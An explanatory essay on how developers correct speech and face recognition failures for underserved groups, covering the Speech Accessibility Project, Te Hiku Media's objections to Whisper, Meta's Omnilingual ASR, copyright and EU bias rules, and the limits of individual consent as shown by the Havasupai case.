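# Consent, trust and compensation for communities whose data would correct AI model failures

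## Why does correcting a model's failure take data from the group it fails?

Speech recognisers, face-analysis systems and language models work better for some people than for others. A speech recogniser that makes few mistakes with typical speakers can get more than a third of the words wrong when the speaker has Parkinson's disease. A model fails a group when it has a markedly higher error rate, or behaves worse, for that group than for others using the same system. Developers usually try to correct such a failure by training the model on data from the people it fails, so they have to ask those people for voice recordings, pictures of their faces or writing samples.

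In an early and well-known case from face analysis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The standard test sets of the time would have hidden most of this gap, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first set, so even a 34.7% error rate on them would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

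The failure was real, and companies needed more varied faces to correct it. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported how Google had collected some. *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) summarised the report. Contract workers hired through the staffing firm Randstad had offered Black people in Atlanta and elsewhere $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game", in which they followed a dot around a phone screen while the phone captured their faces to train a facial recognition system. Many participants later said they had not known this, since the permission was in legal disclaimers. Some workers said they had been told to look for homeless people, as the least likely to talk to the media. Some blamed Google managers for the orders, but one source in The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* said that no Google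 manager was present at the time. Google said it wanted the face unlock on its new phone to be as fair as possible, which was a good reason to want the data. It suspended the programme and later admitted, in a statement carried by the American television station WTSP, that the conduct had broken its own policies on voluntary studies.

Error gaps of this kind persist. In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at certain settings, the face-search system used by British police produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

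### How training leaves a group out

A speech recogniser is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs a recording through the model, compares the output with a correct transcript and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of hours of audio. The algorithm minimises the average error across all the training data, so each group counts in proportion to its share of that data. Suppose a group supplies one recording in a thousand, and the model's error rate on that group is ten times its rate on everyone else. Bringing the group's error rate down to everyone else's would lower the average error by only about 1%.

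Another, simpler reason is that data from other people contains little of the information the model needs. Audiobooks show little about how a person with Parkinson's runs consonants together, or how the words sound when the voice drops to a whisper. Similarly, a model can learn little about a language from the few pages written in it online, or about dark skin from photographs mostly of light-skinned people.

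Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They line up the transcript with what the person actually said, count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower word error rate (WER) is better. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone says five words, "how do you spell exercise". If the transcript reads "how do you feel exercise", there is one substitution and the WER is 1/5, or 20%. If it reads "how to spell exercise", the recogniser has replaced "do" with "to" and dropped "you", so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Most people would prefer the second transcript because it keeps the meaning. WER doesn't measure whether a transcript keeps the meaning, so small differences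 in it deserve some suspicion.

Large differences in error rates follow the make-up of the training data, even among people with no disability. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which error rates for such speakers ranged from 1.1% to 7.4%, depending on how closely their speech resembled the training data.

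Developers usually correct the failure by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. The model keeps most of what it learned about English from general training, and the new recordings shift it towards voices that the general data lacked. A few hundred hours of recordings can therefore make a difference, even when the original training took hundreds of thousands. Those recordings have to come from the group the model fails, unless synthetic speech or recordings from elsewhere can replace them.

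### The Speech Accessibility Project

The best-documented demonstration is the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began in 2023 with people who have Parkinson's disease, then added people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a motor neurone disease) or a past stroke. About 2,000 participants had submitted recordings by the end of September 2025, according to the project's *Coming together to expand voice recognition*.

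Before that, the largest English collection of impaired speech that researchers could share and test on in a standard way held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Google's Project Euphonia had gathered far more, but Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues explain that Google could not share the recordings because the original consent did not cover distribution. Between 2008 and 2023, the best error rates fell by a factor of five for typical speech and three for impaired speech.

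A mentor screens participants and goes through the consent form with them before they record at home on their own equipment. They read out commands for a digital assistant and sentences from novels, and answer open questions such as how to make breakfast for four. Human transcribers then check every recording. The researchers keep the speakers used for testing out of the training set because they want a recogniser that works for a new speaker with Parkinson's without first being trained on that person's voice.

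In their first experiment, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues compared three versions of the base model wav2vec 2.0, each fine-tuned on different transcribed speech. They tested all three on 42 new speakers with Parkinson's. The error rates below are for sentences not in the project's training set.

| Speech used for fine-tuning | Hours | WER, speakers with Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook narrators | 100 | 42.5% |
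| Audiobook narrators | 960 | 36.3% |
| People with Parkinson's | 151 | 23.7% |

The version with 960 hours of audiobooks has an error rate of 3.4% on typical speakers, so the gap at the start was more than tenfold. Adding 860 hours of audiobooks lowered the error rate for people with Parkinson's by about six percentage points. Replacing the audiobooks with less than a sixth as many hours of speech from other people with Parkinson's lowered it by nearly thirteen more.

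Not all of that gain comes from the voices, because the project's recordings also match the test in what people say. On sentences from novels, which suit an audiobook model, fine-tuning cut the error only from 25.4% to 19.6%, even though some of those sentences were in the training set. On answers to open questions, it cut the error from 37.0% to 23.1%. Results also varied widely between speakers, and two of the 42 still had error rates of 67% and 93% after fine-tuning.

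In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) do more to separate the effects of voices and sentences. They fine-tuned a newer public model on about 950 hours of the project's speech and tested it on 124 new speakers, grouped by how badly an off-the-shelf recogniser handled them. They measured errors by character rather than by word. On sentences absent from the training data, fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors for the easiest group and 41% for the hardest, where the error rate fell from 51.9% to 30.6%. The people the original model failed worst therefore gained most, but nearly a third of their characters were still wrong. The researchers did not test whether anyone could use such transcripts.

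Competitions have lowered error rates. For the project's 2025 challenge, Zheng and colleagues released speech from 424 people for training and development and held back another 100 speakers for testing. The baseline was Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of general audio, which had a WER of 17.82% without fine-tuning. The winning team reached 8.11%. (The 17.82% and the earlier 36.3% come from different models and different test speakers, so they aren't directly comparable.) The winners started from another public model and averaged several fine-tuned versions of it, so the new data doesn't account for the whole drop. But every leading system that the organisers describe was an existing model fine-tuned on the project's recordings, and the training set was only 290 hours long.

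The Speech Accessibility Project announced that Microsoft's Azure speech service had improved its accuracy by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability, after training on the project's recordings. The announcement gives no error rates from before and after, so it is hard to know how accurate the service became for any one group. Microsoft also ran its standard tests on typical speech to check that the new data had not made recognition worse for everyone else.

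According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*, a participant receives $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings, or 30 cents each, in three instalments of $60. A caregiver who helps can receive up to $90. Amazon is one of the project's funders, and companies may use the data commercially. Residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, where the university is based, cannot take part because of state privacy laws.

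Anyone who wants the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings must sign a data use agreement. According to the project's *FAQ on using our data*, users may not try to identify participants and must protect the recordings from theft. If a participant withdraws, users must delete that person's data when the project tells them to. The consent form promises that researchers will remove the data from "any future experiments", but this does not cover a model that a company has already trained.

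Even with these terms, the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) struggled to recruit participants, because people did not know or trust the project and some associated research with bad experiences. It turned to nearly 15 organisations that already served the people it wanted to reach. These organisations put 4,500 people in touch with the study, enrolled nearly 2,000 and helped design the recording procedure.

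An arrangement like this has four parties. A contributor is a person whose voice, text, images or annotations enter the dataset. The community is everyone the dataset represents, including the many people with Parkinson's who made no recordings. The steward, here the University of Illinois, holds the data and decides who may use it and how. The developers are the companies and researchers who train models on the data. They include the five funders, who get it first, and the other organisations that have signed the agreement. Intermediaries may also connect these parties. AImpower.org, a nonprofit that recruits people who stutter for the project's latest phase, describes itself in the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announcement as an advocate for the stuttering community.

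These parties want overlapping things, but they face different risks. A contributor gets $180 whether or not speech recognition improves. Other members of the community get any improvement for free. But even though nobody asked them, they could also be harmed if someone misused what the recordings reveal about people who speak as they do.

### Failures that more data will not correct

More data corrects a failure only where missing data caused it. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and found that failures enter at every stage of building a speech recogniser, from collection and annotation through training and evaluation to deployment. For instance, annotators who do not know a dialect may label it wrongly, and any extra recordings they labelled would have the same problem.

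Some failures come from the design of the equipment. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin, so darker faces can come out badly exposed, and collecting more badly exposed photographs does not restore the lost detail. Other failures come from the task the developer set. All three systems in *Gender Shades* sorted people into female and male. A classifier with only those two labels will be wrong about a person who is neither, however many faces it is trained on and however fairly they were collected.

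Bias can also be reduced in deployment, and the British police system is the most instructive case. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the confidence score required for a potential match, which significantly reduced the bias without any new photographs. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about the loss of leads. Wilding and Boffey found that the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the government has since bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The police will still have to choose those settings, and that choice does not depend on data.

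More data also wouldn't fix what officers do with a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face recognition by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better model might have spared her the false match, but officers could also have ruled her out by watching the footage.

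A developer can often find out whether more data would help correct a failure before it asks a group for large amounts. It can fine-tune the model on recordings from a few volunteers and measure the error on others from the same group, much as the Illinois researchers did with Parkinson's. If the error falls, more recordings will probably help. If it hardly changes, the developer does not yet have a good reason to ask the group for more, and should first check the camera, the labels or the threshold.

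## Can developers correct the failure without an agreement?

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned its model on recordings from a few volunteers, found that they help, and asked the group for a few hundred hours more. The group refuses, or agrees only on terms the developer doesn't like. How much the group can insist on depends on what the developer can do without it. If public recordings or a technical shortcut would bring most of the improvement, the developer loses little when the group refuses. If nothing else works, the group can hold out for payment or control over the data.

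### Scraping public recordings

Developers can get round a refusal most simply by taking what people have already put online. OpenAI trained Whisper, the baseline in the 2025 speech challenge, on 680,000 hours of web audio. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the Whisper paper, reports that 117,000 of those hours covered 96 languages other than English. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reported that these included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. By comparison, Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, trained its first speech recogniser on nearly 400 hours from a community campaign, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), by its staff members Duncan, Leoni and colleagues.

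Te Hiku's staff objected to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Its main questions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, were where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result. Context asked OpenAI for comment and got no reply. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori. But OpenAI had already released the model for anyone to download, so retraining could not have recalled the copies.

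Scraping works very well for languages with a lot of audio online. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on about 5 million hours of audio. They measured the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Whisper's CER was 2.0% on a test of eight major European languages, but averaged 22.6% on a different test of 81 languages. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* offers an explanation. Whisper's accuracy in a language closely follows the hours of training data in that language, and most languages had under 1,000 hours.

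A community can also keep some of its best material from developers. Te Hiku did not want to sign over rights to the global video platforms, so it built its own platform. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes an archive there with about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century. Data like this seems to add a good deal to what OpenAI scraped. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a short summary of the essay, Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on data it manages and the error rate fell significantly, but Te Hiku declined to use the model on ethical grounds.

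A developer with plenty of scraped Māori data still needs to test whether its model gets the language right, and the public tests are unreliable. One of the most common, FLEURS, uses Wikipedia sentences that were translated into about a hundred languages and read aloud. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori part as they would a student's work. They found only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and some recordings in which the speaker misread the sentence. The translations also contained beginners' mistakes.

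Having so few speakers is a problem even if they all read perfectly. In the Illinois experiment on Parkinson's, fine-tuning still left two of the 42 test speakers with very high error rates. A test on four random speakers from those 42 would have missed both about 82% of the time.

Te Hiku therefore made its own test, Te Taumata, with about ten hours of speech from 37 people. They include four native speakers born before 1930, younger speakers, and people who switch between Māori and English mid-conversation. Duncan and colleagues noticed that as their recogniser got better on the oldest speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. A developer that tunes its model to FLEURS could therefore make it worse at recognising the speech that matters most to this community. The speech company ElevenLabs advertises a WER of 3.1% on FLEURS in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. That is decent evidence that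 its product can handle formal Māori read aloud, but little evidence of how well it handles conversation or elders' speech. Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the community's sovereignty over its language, so outside developers have to ask before they can test their models on it.

### Other languages and a handful of examples

A developer can also use data from other languages. Many sounds recur across languages, so a model that can transcribe a thousand languages can make a fair attempt at one that was absent from its training data.

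Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Meta first trained the model on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, hiding stretches of audio and having the model pick the missing sound from a set that also contained wrong ones. Meta then trained it further on recordings with transcripts. For one version, Meta put several transcribed recordings before each new recording in the same language, so that the model learned to take its spelling and script from the examples. Someone who speaks an uncovered language can now give this version up to ten recorded sentences with transcripts and get a usable first draft of the next transcript, with no further training.

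Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages that they had left out of the transcribed training data. Without any examples from the language, the best model had an average CER of 26.3%. The average fell to 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten. In German, one of the 32, the model without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", getting the sounds nearly right but the spelling wrong. With examples, it produced "was komt als nächstes". The test conditions somewhat favored the method, because half of the languages were well recorded and the examples came from the same datasets as the test recordings.

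Ten sentences is very little to ask for. One willing speaker could supply them in an afternoon, whatever the rest of the community thought. But a CER of 14.4% means that about one character in seven is wrong, and to do much better a developer needs hours of speech. The results for Meta's largest standard model, which had transcribed training data in every language, follow the number of hours closely:

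| Transcribed training speech in the language | Languages | Share with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 36% |

About ten hours is therefore enough for most languages, at least on the tests Meta had, many of which use clean recordings of people reading. Below ten hours, the results vary widely. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for 11 languages with between five and ten hours each. For Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language in eastern Germany, the best model had a CER under 2%. For Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, no model got below 29%. Part of the reason may be that Upper Sorbian is related to Polish and Czech, which are large, well-recorded languages, although the quality of the recordings probably matters too.

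Meta also commissioned new recordings through local organisations, which recruited and paid native speakers, and aimed for ten hours from ten people in each language. This produced 3,350 hours of training speech in 348 languages. Keren and colleagues tested the effect of the new data, in which they included recordings from a Mozilla project that Meta had supported, by training one model with it and one without. On languages that were new to the training data, the character error rate (CER) was 47.0% without the new recordings and 22.6% with them.

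The CER also fell, from 39.5% to 11.5%, on 13 languages that other datasets already covered. Part of that gain comes from testing on the same kind of recording the model had trained on. Still, the older datasets mostly held clean recordings of people reading aloud, which had prepared the model poorly for natural speech with background noise. Even with its resources, Meta paid for recordings in hundreds of languages, which is good evidence that scraping and borrowing data were not enough.

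Keren and colleagues argue that large technology companies that use language data should pay to create and maintain it. They describe their own payments as part of a mutually beneficial arrangement, not charity. They also acknowledge that some communities may prefer to volunteer, and that some people may feel financial pressure to hand over data, though the team did not see this happen.

Testing also requires speakers, because someone has to transcribe the test recordings. Keren and colleagues excluded languages with less than 30 minutes of test speech from the table. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) estimates that transcribing 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews by hand would take 508 hours, or 40 hours of work for each hour of audio. Speakers also need to check the data for basic errors. When proficient speakers reviewed small samples of Meta's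 commissioned data in 206 languages, they found recordings or transcripts under the wrong language label in 20 of the languages.

### Synthetic data

Developers could generate training audio with a speech synthesiser instead of recording speakers. They would collect text, have the synthesiser read it aloud and train the recogniser on the result, using the text as an exact transcript. This should help most when the recogniser lacks vocabulary. For example, a synthesiser that already produces good Māori speech could read out thousands of place names.

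Synthetic speech should help much less when the model lacks voices, because the synthesiser needs recordings of the kind of people it imitates. If it has recordings of only five people with Parkinson's, it will mostly produce variations on those five voices.

Synthetic text has a similar weakness. Even the professional translators behind FLEURS wrongly used *taumaha*, a Māori word for something physically or emotionally heavy, to describe heavy traffic. A translation program that made such mistakes would pass them on to every model trained on its output.

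Synthetic speech is also unsuitable for the final test. If the synthesiser gets a tremor wrong, a recogniser trained and tested on its output can score very well and still fail real people. So the developer needs real recordings from some people to build the synthesiser and from others to test the recogniser.

### What copyright law allows

The developer also needs a legal right to use what it collects. Copyright gives a community only partial protection, because it covers particular works, such as a song, a dictionary or a radio programme, for a limited time. Grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation have no identifiable author, and the law does not treat them as works. Te Hiku can own the copyright in an interview it broadcast, but nobody can own the copyright in te reo. Outsiders have sometimes tried to claim parts of a language. Context reports that Air New Zealand angered Indigenous leaders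 in 2019 when it tried to trademark a logo containing "kia ora", the everyday Māori greeting.

The people who own the recordings are often not the people speaking in them. Keren and colleagues mention a dataset covering nearly 700 languages that comes entirely from public Bible recordings. A publisher could license such a collection to a developer without asking any of the speakers.

If the owners object, a developer in the United States can plead fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence from AI companies that had trained language models on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales, but added that such copying would often be illegal. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware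 had rejected the defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries in the Westlaw legal database to train a rival search tool. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also found in September 2026 that this was not fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). The appeals court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use is still an open question.

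The ROSS case probably matters most to communities that have products of their own. A company that copied Te Hiku's recordings to build a competing Māori speech recogniser would resemble ROSS more than a company that copied a hobbyist's videos would.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, which the directive calls text and data mining. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is written on the assumption that this can cover training models. Owners can opt out, except from mining by research organisations for scientific research. For online material, they must do so in a machine-readable form. A radio station can therefore opt out for its own archive, but not on behalf of everyone else who has posted something in the language.

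Communities have little other legal protection. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not outside them. He also said that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data, or even to let them see it.

### The EU's rule on correcting bias

Some data has stronger protection than copyright provides. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include data on health and ethnic origin. To use such data, a company usually needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other grounds. This can make a model's failure harder to correct. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that a developer has to know people's ethnicity to test for ethnic bias.

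The AI Act therefore contains an exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote it, replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The old exception covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The new one also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. This extension could bring dictation apps within the rule, since they would rarely count as high-risk.

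The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the use of sensitive data need only be "necessary". Parliament and the member states raised this to "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A developer also has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
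- The developer limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can reach the data, and the developer controls and documents their access.
- The developer does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
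- The developer's records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Under the extension, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

Opinions differ on whether the exception is good. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) stresses that biased AI can harm disabled people, which is a good reason to have the exception. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, counts the exception among the changes that weaken or complicate existing safeguards.

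This provision does little to help a developer when people refuse to provide data. It allows the developer to analyse sensitive data that it already holds lawfully, without asking for explicit consent, but not to make anyone record anything. The ban on access by others would rule out a shared dataset like the one in Illinois, and the duty to delete would stop a company from keeping the recordings for its next model. A company that wants to share the data or keep it needs another legal ground, which in practice will usually mean asking people.

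### How strong the fallback is

A developer can do a lot without permission if a language is widely recorded. It can scrape thousands of hours of speech, the law on training is unsettled but often favors developers, and speakers who object have no copyright in the language to enforce. Māori has relatively few speakers, but OpenAI still found more than a thousand hours of it. A community in this position can bargain with whatever it kept offline, such as recordings of its elders, and with a test good enough for the developer to find out whether its product works.

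A developer has much less to fall back on when hardly anyone has recorded the language. It may start from a character error rate near 47%, and it cannot measure that rate without people who speak and write the language. But the community has less leverage than this suggests, because a single member can supply the ten sentences needed for a rough version. The developer may also decide not to support the language at all, in which case withholding data puts no pressure on it. Keren and colleagues note that the field tends to see small languages as a lot of work for a modest return.

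Developers will find it hardest to avoid an agreement when they need data from people with a medical condition. Few public recordings come with both a diagnosis and an accurate transcript, and the Illinois experiment showed that recordings of other people are a poor substitute. The law is also strictest about health data. But a developer doesn't need everyone with Parkinson's to agree. The 2025 challenge drew its training data from hundreds of people, so one person's refusal makes almost no difference. Many people would have to refuse together to put real pressure on a developer, perhaps through the patient organisations that the Illinois project relied on to find participants.

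## What can individual consent settle?

Developers usually collect this kind of data by asking people one at a time to sign a consent form. Consent changes what others may do to a person, so a recording that would be an intrusion without it can be acceptable with it. But a signature has this effect only under certain conditions, which come mostly from medical ethics:

- Information: the researcher tells the person what will happen and what the risks are.
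- Understanding: the person grasps what this means.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces, tricks or unduly pressures the person.
- Competence: the person is able to make this kind of decision.
- Specificity: the person agrees to something definite, and the researcher keeps to it.
- Revocability: the person can change their mind later.

Model training strains most of these, because the same recordings can train any number of models for purposes nobody had thought of when the person spoke. Viljoen (2021) notes in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that the uses of data change as technologies and business models do, so a single consent decision at the start suits them badly.

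HeardAI, a project at Michigan State University, records people who stutter or have other speech differences for about an hour each, to make voice AI work better for them. Its *Research Participant Information and Consent Form* informs participants fairly well. It names uses that a less thorough form might leave out, such as commercial products, emotion detection and speaker identification, and it warns that someone who knows the participant could recognise their voice. But the uses are only examples, and one of them extends to "other advanced voice and video-based AI applications", which could be nearly anything.

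It is harder to ensure that people understand what they are agreeing to. Viljoen cites a 2008 estimate that an average user would need 76 days to read all the privacy policies they encounter in a year. Someone who reads every word may still not understand what it means for a company to license a model trained on their voice. HeardAI asks participants to confirm that they have understood the form, which is weak evidence that they have. The Illinois project's mentors, who go through the form with each participant, can at least answer questions.

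HeardAI pays up to $50, which is unlikely to put much pressure on most people. The timing of the payment is more worrying, because participants lose the right to withdraw when they submit their recordings but are paid only after the team has checked them. Anyone who has second thoughts must therefore withdraw before the money arrives.

Competence to consent raises fewer new problems, as long as researchers don't mistake unclear speech for an inability to decide. It matters more for archives, because an elder who gave a radio interview in 1960 could not have agreed to its use in training a speech recogniser, and may no longer be alive to ask.

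HeardAI's form is weakest on specificity and revocability. To take part, a participant must let the team share the recordings, and any models built with them, for research or commercial purposes "related to voice technology". The form has no box for someone who wants to help with speech recognition but not with speaker identification.

### The Havasupai case

The best-known dispute over how specific consent must be involved blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin had studied the tribe since 1963 and had a strong relationship with it. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist at ASU.

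The Arizona Court of Appeals gave the fullest account of what followed in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), where procedure required it to view the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a grant application to study it among them, and the application succeeded.

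According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990. The court counted more than 200 donors between 1990 and 1992, while *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports about 400 by 1994. The university's ethics board approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, but *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that donors said nobody had made the schizophrenia research clear to them. The consent form allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the donors believed they were giving blood for diabetes research.

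In November 1991 Markow reported that tribe members varied too little genetically for her to link their diabetes to their genes. The diabetes work soon ended, but researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the blood. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai's belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

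The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a student's dissertation defence, asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, and got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. Lawyers for 29 members wrote that many of their clients now feared going to the health clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis.

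The tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A trial judge dismissed both cases because the letters announcing the claims had not given facts to support the sums demanded, including $50 million for the tribe. The appeals court revived them in 2008. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each if shared equally (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*). The university also apologised, returned the blood, offered scholarships and promised to help seek outside funding for a clinic and a high school, according to a joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010). Markow denied wrongdoing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the donors' consent had covered the later studies.

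Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* argues that the form's wording would have permitted the additional studies. That seems right for the schizophrenia studies but doubtful for the migration studies, because migration is not a disorder. The article also argues that a consent form is only evidence of an agreement, and that what the researchers told people counts too. This persuasive point should worry any developer that tells volunteers its project will help people who stutter and then relies on a clause about voice technology in general.

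### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

The donors thought they had given specific consent, which covers one study or purpose, so researchers must ask again for anything else. The form asked for something closer to broad consent, which covers a category of future uses. Broad consent saves researchers from having to find people again years later. But *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, warns that when guidelines recommend broad consent to "future research", researchers may get to interpret what that includes.

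Tiered consent lets people choose which uses of their data to allow. The Stanford article suggests letting a donor choose between any research, diabetes research only, and nothing beyond the present study. It cites preliminary research in which people preferred having these choices and better understood what they had agreed to. For voice data, useful tiers might separate academic from commercial use, and speech recognition from speaker identification or voice cloning. HeardAI's form is partly tiered. Participants can refuse to appear in public demonstrations or to have their recordings put in research databases, but not commercial use.

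With dynamic consent, the project keeps in touch with contributors after the recording, usually through an online account, and they accept or refuse each new use as it comes up. This handles unforeseen uses best, but the steward has to keep contact details, so it cannot cut every link between people and their recordings. It also has to treat silence as a refusal, or dynamic consent becomes broad consent. Dynamic consent works only while the steward controls later uses. Once a developer has released a model trained on the recordings, a customer can use it in new ways without asking anyone.

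### What one person's data does to others

Even if the researchers in Arizona had used an excellent tiered consent form, and every donor had ticked a box for migration research, the papers would still have made claims about the ancestry of all the Havasupai, including those who gave no blood. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that research on anonymous samples can still stigmatise a group if the samples carry the group's name.

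In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) distinguish three ways one person's disclosures can expose another. An observer can learn about someone through their social ties (as when a friend uploads an address book), through their similarity to people whose traits are known, or through how other people's disclosures make that person stand out. Training a speech recogniser relies mostly on similarity.

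In a hypothetical dialect community of 10,000 speakers, a developer recruits 100 people, all properly informed and willing, and fine-tunes a model that then recognises the whole dialect. The other 9,900 have not consented. Many will be pleased, because dictation and subtitles now work for them. But an employer can now search its recorded calls for what they say, and the police can automatically transcribe their tapped phone calls. These uses would be possible even if all 9,900 had refused to take part. At the $180 per person that the Speech Accessibility Project pays, the developer would pay contributors $18,000 in total.

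Viljoen distinguishes a contributor's "vertical" relation to the company that collects the data from their "horizontal" relation to other people who share the relevant trait. In her example, Adam, a former gang member, posts a picture of his tattoo online, hoping it will help identify other members. A company trains a tattoo-recognition tool on such pictures, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam stronger rights over his picture would not help Ben, because Adam approves of the use.

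The argument against relying on individual consent can be set out like this:

1. A model trained on some people's data learns features that they share with others.
2. Whoever uses the model can then act on those others, whether or not they gave any data.
3. So the others have an interest in whether the data is collected and how it is used.
4. A contributor's consent waives only the contributor's own claims.
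5. So even perfect consent from every contributor leaves the others' interests unaddressed.

The first two premises are empirical, and the Illinois experiment on new speakers with Parkinson's supports them for speech. The third premise is hard to deny once the uses include phone tapping, and the fourth is part of what consent normally means. Viljoen accordingly argues in the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* that the problem remains even under "gold standard consent".

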